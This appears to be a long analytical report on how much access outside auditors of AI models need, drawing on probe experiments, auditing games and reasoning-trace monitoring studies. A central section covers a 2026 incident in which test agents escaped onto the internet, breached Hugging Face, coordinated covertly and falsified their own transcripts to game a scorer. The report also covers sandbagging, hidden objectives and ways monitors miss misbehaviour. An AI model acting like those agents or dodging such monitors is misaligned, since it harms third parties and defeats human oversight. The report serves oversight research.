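Thirty times as much data nearly made up for not seeing a hidden layer, which may be enough, depending on the standard the auditor has to meet. At a score of 0.90, a probe rates an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie in 10 out of 100 pairs, compared with 2 at 0.98. Auditors can reach 0.90 by collecting more conversations, but no amount of data in the experiment brought the average score to 0.95 without access to a hidden layer.

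A developer could give auditors most of the benefit of full access by disclosing the activations of only the layer nearest the output. That layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

Generalizing from that would be risky. On Mistral, the smallest of the four models, deeper layers kept improving the results, and extra data could make up for missing layers. With the reply text alone, scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. The layer nearest the input also mattered in the test for false reports, and a developer that disclosed only the layer nearest the output would have withheld it.

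### How far the results reach

The lie detectors' most serious limit was that they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. In one kind that Goyal and colleagues tested, a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has said he means harm. In another, it chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral circumstances. With the most data and full access, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones.

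Extra access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. When models changed their answers under pressure, the probes did best with a short summary of the model's word probabilities, and did worse as they received hidden layers. With 3,000 conversations, the scores for this kind of lie were 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More data also tended to lower the scores. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. If so, auditors with full access could be confident in a detector that misses the lies they most need to catch.

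The other two tasks are further from real audits because their classifiers took only five numbers as input and learned from synthetic data. They show how such trades can work, but not how much an auditor of a commercial chatbot would gain. Even in the third task, "compute" meant a probe with at most 30,000 parameters. A real auditor is more likely to use computing power to run thousands of test conversations or AI agents that investigate the model.

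The experiment also covered only part of the access Casper and colleagues had asked for. The probes used the model's activations, but the experiment did not include access to weights, gradients or training data, or the ability to train the model further. Goyal and colleagues list weights and training data as topics for later work. They also note that other methods might do better with the same resources, so their scores are minimums. But their level curves show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by its score on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect a lower score.

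Every probe was trained on labelled examples. Auditors who use 3,000 conversations in place of access to the hidden layers also need to know which conversations contain lies. If they have to get those labels from the developer, the substitute depends on the company that refused them access.

### Finding a hidden objective

Other research uses people or AI agents instead of probes as auditors. In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, which means exploiting flaws in how its training scores it, and to keep that objective secret.

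According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The team that did not could only query the model through an API, the interface that ordinary customers' software uses. Goyal and colleagues contrast this team with one that had the weights and the training data and found the objective.

The game seems to be strong evidence that access helps auditors, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered. The losing team lacked both the model's internals and the training data, and if the data gave the objective away, a team with the data alone might have won. Only one team had API access, so it may also have failed partly because of who was on it.

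Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post from July 2025, describes a way to repeat the game many times by replacing the human teams with AI agents. The agents could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in activations. A single agent found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The gain came from more computing power and better organisation, with no additional access to the model.

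The researchers also reported that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both "key to winning". This supports giving auditors access to model internals, but again alongside training data. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models and got a different result. They trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each version learned its behaviour from either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. This produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess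 was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could use only ordinary chat. The three best tools were black-box. One let the agent choose the opening words of the model's reply, another had the model write the user's next message, and the third had it continue plain text outside any conversation. The basic versions of these tools made almost no difference, but the success rates rose to 51.6, 53.2 and 58.0 per cent when a second AI model generated a wide range of prompts for them.

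The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had mild training against confessing it. On models with stricter training against confession, agents with these tools did slightly worse than agents with chat alone. On the hardest group, no tool, white-box or not, improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

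One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. An auditor without access to internals would have done just as well in this case.

This does not show that the internals contained less information. In another model, which secretly cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool pointed to patterns connected with competitive programming problems, but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion and asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might have used the clue better. Agents also neglected black-box tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic form of plain text completion, they never used it.

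Black-box methods also differ in the access they require. Anyone with an account can use ordinary chat, the baseline in the comparison. The best black-box tools require more control over how text reaches the model, which a developer may not offer to customers. So an auditor who loses access to a model's internals may still need the developer's permission to use the best replacement.

### Models that hide and models that do not

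How well outputs can substitute for internals also depends on how openly the model misbehaves. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an easy case. They trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human researcher then classified all five correctly within two hours.

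Outputs were sufficient for this audit without anyone having to look at activations, but the work required a skilled human reader. The agent's own summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, lost among thousands of examples of milder misbehaviour.

Concealment makes auditing much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and another tried to work out which were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability in a test. Some of the models sandbagged unless they received a password. The first team gave the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

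After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They relied heavily on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Both methods failed against models that had learned to imitate a weaker model, because their wrong answers looked like a weaker model's real mistakes. Probes on the activations were more promising and correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to the models' odd habits.

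Training the models further worked best. A single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the harmless models, so the auditors still could not reliably tell the two kinds apart, and they got two out of five right in the end. But the training would have been enough for an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do, not whether it was hiding anything. For that purpose, permission to train the model was more useful than permission to read its activations. Under de facto white-box access, a developer could allow such training without handing over the weights.

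In all these games, researchers planted the flaws on purpose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviour that arose by itself. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because two variable names, "max" and "min", misled it. When the researchers renamed the variables "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. This kind of investigation requires only the ability to send prompts and costs about $1 to $2.

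Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied or for any of the three families of predictor, though all three tools had helped in earlier auditing games.

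One proposed explanation for the difference is that the flaws in the games were implanted. Narrow training can leave a conspicuous trace, such as activity related to a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is in the conversation itself, so nothing looks out of place. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. If this explanation is right, the games have made internals seem more useful for finding ordinary faults than they are.

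*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that current interpretability tools do not clearly help AI agents that investigate models, and that these agents can work from behaviour alone. Its evidence for the first claim is the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, so the review and the experiment should not count as separate findings.

As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, that experiment favours outputs in one respect, because an auditor could settle every question in it by changing the prompt and running the model again. They also excluded tools that alter activations, since using these would come close to running the test itself. Developers examine internals mainly when no such test exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being evaluated and did not say so. Prompts may not settle that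 question, and Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for tools for reading internals there too. An auditor who loses access to internals in such a case may lose an unreliable method and have nothing to replace it.

### Whether auditors switch

The experiments support different answers for different audits. Auditors can estimate a fairness gap from outputs and lose very little. They can detect a familiar kind of lie fairly well if they have enough labelled conversations. If they must determine whether a developer is falsifying its answers and can see only yes-or-no answers, they have no useful alternative. The sensible response is then to demand more access or decline the job. Under the substitution argument, auditors would switch methods only in the first two cases, and the switch would make the audit noticeably cruder only in the second.

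Goyal and colleagues would like auditors and developers to use such results in negotiation. A company that will not disclose its model's internals could offer more queries or computing power instead, and both sides would know roughly how much was enough. This would be a planned substitution, with the loss measured beforehand. But drawing a model's level curves requires full access to it, so auditors without that access would have to borrow curves from other models, which could mislead them, as Mistral's results show.

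None of this shows what auditors do when a developer refuses them access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) states that companies' growing secrecy about their data and models makes black-box methods more desirable. This is close to the substitution argument, but the paper does not test it. Its list of who usually has which access suggests why a test would be difficult. A company's internal teams typically have white-box access and trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, while independent researchers and users see only outputs. If researchers have always worked from outputs, their use of black-box methods does not show that they switched from another method.

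Evidence of a switch would have to come from auditors who lost access or who examine both open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. If the latter study the internals of open models but only the outputs of closed ones, restrictions are probably shaping their methods. If they rarely look inside even when they can, the more likely reason is that the tools take too much work for what they reveal, as one would expect from several of these experiments. Outsiders would struggle to identify auditors who have lost access, because the contracts that grant it are rarely public.

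## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Three researchers who investigated the 2026 Hugging Face breach published the terms of their access. Their report also shows how they worked without the AI model central to their inquiry.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that agents in the test (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They compromised parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

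### One investigation, two publishers

Goyal and colleagues refer to a "sole external investigation" of the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credits a 91-page analysis to two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, so news readers could easily think that the two groups investigated separately.

METR and Redwood Research carried out a single joint investigation and published the same report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on both their websites. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. The third investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, is Redwood's chief scientist and worked under contract to METR.

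The METR and Redwood team was the only independent outsider to study the agents' behaviour. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI. As the victim, Hugging Face was not an outsider either, though it published its own account in July with code and evidence from its systems.

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day the investigators published theirs. Where the two reports agree, they only partly confirm each other, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

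### The terms

In late July, The Decoder reported that METR was urging AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. On July 29, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI that covered part of what it had asked for.

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and METR found that the test did contribute. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

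OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later, which may be why Forlini gave the narrower dates. The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

The outside investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. This restriction was unusual because a company guarding trade secrets would normally block outsiders but let its staff use the model. OpenAI said it had closed off a dangerous model to both. The gain in safety may well have justified the investigators' loss of access.

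OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. It allowed 30 of the more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but METR could have used the statement to warn them if it and OpenAI disagreed about a serious cut.

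The investigators also faced informal pressure, which is harder to assess. They changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

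The outside investigators had little legal leverage. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

### Working from the record

The investigators had a detailed record of what the main model had done, but not the model itself. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had found a way to leave one another messages in shared internal software. OpenAI supplied a copy of this improvised message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning trace. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

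They did not get all of this at once. The table shows what they had on each visit, according to METR.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | Estimated share of agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Not yet estimated |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30 per cent |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90 per cent |

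To estimate how much they were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. In the second round, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the test, which produced the figure of roughly 30 per cent. When the investigators repeated their test with the final set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and probably identified the agent behind six more.

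The investigators revised their findings after a third visit, when they learned that agents had tampered with their own transcripts so that the record showed false results for some commands. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such tampering, and an earlier search for deception had missed it. The investigators had also mistakenly thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage of some project. It was usually the name of an agent coordinating hundreds of others.

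OpenAI first chose to let the investigators publish with incomplete data and a warning about its limits. It supplied the fuller set after their second draft described how much was missing. The substitution argument does not anticipate that investigators might respond to restricted access by documenting what they cannot see, rather than switching methods or giving up. Documenting the gaps may work only when the developer wants the published report to look thorough.

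### An AI reads the transcripts

The investigators did change their method in one respect: they had AI agents do most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words. Three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 2,700 days. The investigators would therefore have had to delegate the reading even without the six-day limit, but the limit did restrict how much of the AI's work they could check.

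The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute for the work.

This method was cruder than careful human reading because it explained the agents' behaviour less reliably. The AI analysts made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-sounding description, and the AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI analyst review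 the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

### What the record could support

The investigators' most useful conclusion, suggested by the agents' reasoning traces, was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's early account as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Agents on the message board had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the software would reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the software did not make that check, and the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

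OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two explanations for the agents' behavior. A primary driver was the search for solutions online, but in many cases agents kept attacking after they had the answer because they were worried about the scorer. Someone who saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to tell the two motives apart.

Their evidence on concealment is weaker. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about deceiving people. In a few cases, agents considered alerting a human, but none did. These findings came largely from searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have overlooked signs of intent to deceive people if it was inclined to excuse the agents.

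The record was also incomplete. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared software on July 6, it erased an earlier message board. Technical resets later removed parts of many transcripts. OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, after agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered any, but could not rule it out.

### A gap that more records would not fill

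In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) classify investigations after incidents by what the investigator can obtain. They use the same three labels as model audits but give two of them wider meanings. Their white-box access includes training data, and grey-box access covers records of the system in use, such as its instructions, logs and agents' actions.

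Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example is a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model has white-box access and can test whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. The financial firm has grey-box access, so it can trace the assistant's instructions and the documents it retrieved, but cannot look inside the model. A regulator with black-box access may have to build a stand-in model and experiment on that, which supports a less confident conclusion. They point out that there is no standard procedure for getting more evidence from the company that holds the model.

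Under this scheme, METR's team had grey-box access, but it could not ask the model new questions, as auditors with black-box access usually can. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect such mixtures and treat their three levels as rough shorthand.

Investigators who can run a model can change one circumstance and see whether the behaviour changes, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed two variables in some code. A transcript contains the reasons an agent wrote down, but investigators can't use it to test what the agent would have done under other conditions. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances, but without the model, the investigators could hardly have answered it anyway.

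Transcripts were therefore a poor substitute for the model on this question. With both, an investigator could have found a possible cause in a transcript and then tested it on the model. METR would have wanted the transcripts even if it had the model, since Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* lists them as part of METR's general approach, along with interviews and a study of training conditions. The investigators' reliance on transcripts is therefore weak evidence that losing the model caused them to switch methods.

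Other questions went unanswered because the agreement left them out, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. The investigators also did not study the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until July 19. More transcripts from that week would have helped them understand that attack, even without access to the model.

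On some of these matters, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account. For instance, the company reported that agents increasingly probed for hidden files and evaluation code during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. The outside team did not check this claim, though it may be accurate.

### The pause and the government inquiries

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of the training of its most advanced models for two weeks in August, according to Axios. A pause is a blunt measure because it stops harmless work along with dangerous work. If OpenAI had paused because outsiders could not see enough, the pause would support the argument that restricting one oversight method shifts oversight toward cruder ones.

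OpenAI describes the delay as part of its response to the breach. It also says it was strengthening its safeguards because of the abilities of its next model, Astra. Neither reason concerns the limits on METR's team.

The pause does resemble a halt by a developer that no longer trusts its own checks. OpenAI had far more access than any outsider and still missed the danger. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI missed the danger because it did not understand the importance of the evidence it had, not because a rule prevented it from looking.

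Two government inquiries have even less connection to the terms of METR's investigation. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September over the breach itself, Axios reported. The other, by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, covers the whole AI industry. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so those terms cannot have prompted it. The FTC can compel companies to hand over records, so its inquiry could lead to closer examination than OpenAI allowed METR.

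### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators can watch a model's training and talk to the people who build it. They would have closer access than METR's team had at OpenAI, so hosting them would be a move away from cruder methods.

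The published reasons for embedding evaluators relate more closely to limited access, but they do not concern METR's terms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the breach to argue that outsiders should not have to wait for a finished model, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models itself, was objecting to the usual limits on testing before release. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) instead reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his proposal after researchers had left the company and voiced fears about the technology. Goyal and colleagues discuss both METR's restrictions and embedded evaluators, but do not claim that one led to the other.

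During the autumn, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Meanwhile, METR was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's own models had broken into outside organisations' systems.

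By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from the security industry. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said six people could not audit a company like Anthropic, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR's experience at OpenAI supports his concern, since its team needed AI to read the records of a single incident.

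Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, evaluators could gain access to documents but lose some of the conversations that would help them decide which to read.

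On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on September 12. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House later in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

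## Reasoning traces: who may read them and for what use

METR's team could judge why the agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI let the team read the agents' raw reasoning traces. Few other outsiders have this access, so most have to judge a model by other evidence.

OpenAI also wants to limit what its own software does with traces during training, giving up one use of them so that they stay worth reading.

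### Why developers hide raw traces

The practice goes back at least to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasoned at length before it answered. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, ChatGPT displayed a summary of the model's chain of thought.

Developers have commercial reasons for hiding the rest. A rival that collects enough raw traces can train its own model to imitate them and gain some of the reasoning ability that the first company paid to develop. It could also train on answers alone, but traces show the steps that led to them. Hiding traces also protects private information. For example, a bank's customer assistant might repeat the bank's confidential instructions or personal details from a file in its trace while deciding what to leave out of a reply.

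Raw traces may also contain things that developers train models to keep out of their answers, including plans to misbehave, which is why they are useful to overseers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of about 40 from AI companies, universities and testing organisations, explained this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They also considered whether developers should show traces to users, who could then report problems, but made no recommendation either way. They warned that this might backfire, because a company that published its models' traces would have legal and reputational reasons to train the models to write harmless-looking ones.

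*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the same worry as its reason for not recommending public disclosure. This position is convenient for companies that also want to keep traces from their rivals, though it may still be right. The worry applies much less to showing traces to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement, because auditors who cannot publish what they read put little pressure on a company to tidy the traces.

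### Who can read them

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read everything it writes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) had complete traces and actions for every model it studied, because all were open.

Even a rival developer has only patchy access to the reasoning traces of other companies' closed models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) compared the company's models with three outside models that gave access to full traces: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. The last two are open-weight models from Chinese developers. Anthropic had released newer models by then, and none of the three came from Google.

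Researchers who cannot read a closed model's traces can read an open model's instead. They keep the more revealing method, but they may learn little about the closed model, which is often more capable and more widely used. The substitution argument concerns overseers who change their method, so it does not describe this response well.

Outside evaluators negotiate their access one model at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on its most capable released model, describes tests by two outside evaluators. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning traces on two of them. It had no access to the traces of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute also based its findings partly on Astra's raw traces.

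Apollo's access has since improved. Under the agreement OpenAI signed in November 2026, six Apollo staff are to work inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz quotes the terms, which cover unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers.

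OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what it can show. Apollo may therefore read traces that readers of its reports never see, much as METR's team did after the Hugging Face breach.

### What outsiders use instead

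A summary is the closest replacement for a trace, but also the hardest to check. Overseers often catch misbehaviour through a single blunt phrase in the trace. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" while working. A summary may say only that the model looked for another way to complete the task, which is accurate but doesn't help overseers catch the misbehaviour. Readers who have only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out. METR's team had the same problem with its AI analysts' summaries, but could go back to the transcripts.

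Outsiders can also question the model about what it did. OpenAI tried this in its December 2025 research, with follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Automated monitors got better at judging the original behaviour when they could read the models' reasoning traces for these questions, and improved less when they saw only the replies. OpenAI concluded that the models were less forthcoming in their answers than in their reasoning. It had tried only a few question formats and called the results preliminary.

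Records of actions are better evidence when the action is plainly harmful. If an agent deletes a company's backups, monitors can recognize the harm without reading its reasoning trace, and OpenAI thinks they could flag many severe cases this way. Poor work is much harder to judge. If a model does badly in a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or was sandbagging. The auditors in the UK institute's game failed to solve this problem.

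Apollo's tests of Astra show how much a reasoning trace can change the interpretation of a model's actions. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting, and 50.6 per cent at the highest, Astra's traces contained signs that it knew it was being evaluated. Partly because of these signs, and partly because it had so little time, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. An evaluator who could see only the labels would have had much less reason to doubt that Astra was well aligned.

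Apollo could not make the same check on Sol, so it compared Astra's awareness of testing with that of GPT-5.5, an older model, which showed such awareness in 27.7 per cent of samples. This is a small, clear case of an overseer responding to a restriction on traces. Apollo used the same measure of awareness, rather than a cruder one, on a model whose traces it could read, but the comparison was less relevant.

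In the UK institute's tests, reasoning traces made Astra look worse in one respect and better in another. The institute gave the model difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software, and in 2 of 500 runs when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

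The reasoning traces make it unlikely that Astra attacked without ever thinking about the limits of its task, since it considered those limits in every run of a subset that the institute examined. A record of the attacks alone would not show this. Astra also often considered whether the whole situation was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the situation was simulated, the attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. The institute has not settled whether this was the case and is running further experiments.

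### Measuring the gap

OpenAI's December 2025 study compared AI monitors that read another model's reasoning traces with AI monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. The monitors had to judge what the model had done and why. The suite had 13 evaluations of three types, with 24 test settings in total.

In an intervention test, researchers change the model's task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

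OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. For example, a monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) emphasises that a model may give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Intervention tests therefore need an extra step to estimate how many of the hinted answers the hint caused. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 20 per cent of runs without a hint and in 80 per cent with it. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it accounts for at least 60/80, or three-quarters, of those answers in the hinted runs. It would be unfair to expect a monitor to find the hint's influence in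 all of them.

In almost every setting, monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and answers. OpenAI's announcement gave no single figure for the gap, which varied a lot. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. In Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can recognise reasoning aimed at pleasing the user, even the traces revealed very little. OpenAI repeated the comparison in September 2026 with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and monitors with access to traces again did substantially better.

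When OpenAI let monitors of its o4-mini model reason for longer before giving a verdict, all of them improved, but those that could read traces improved faster, so the gap remained. In the audit experiments by Goyal and colleagues, extra data could partly replace access to a model's internals. In OpenAI's test, computing power worked more like a complement to access, because monitors gained more from reading traces when they had longer to reason. OpenAI reported this comparison for only one model, so the result may not hold generally.

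Developers can also make traces more informative by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that such a model can come close to the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The developer gives up a little ability and uses much more computing, a sacrifice OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". In the terms of the worked example with methods A and B, the developer keeps using the better method and accepts this sacrifice. OpenAI trained each model in that study only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

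In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a fault in their earlier tests at OpenAI. They ran each problem 30 times with a hint and 30 times without, and kept the problems where the hint seemed to have an effect. But about half of all useless hints will seem to have some effect by chance, and no monitor can find an influence that doesn't exist. They now use 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether a hint works and score the monitor on the rest. The change removed an apparent decline, late in one training run, in how well monitors could detect sandbagging. By then, too few real cases of sandbagging remained to measure anything.

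Guan and colleagues also released most of the test data so that other developers could report comparable results. Outsiders can use it on any model whose traces they can read. For OpenAI's models, anyone without access to the raw traces still depends on the company's figures.

### Keeping graders away from traces

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Graders are often AI models too, and the developer has to decide what they may see.

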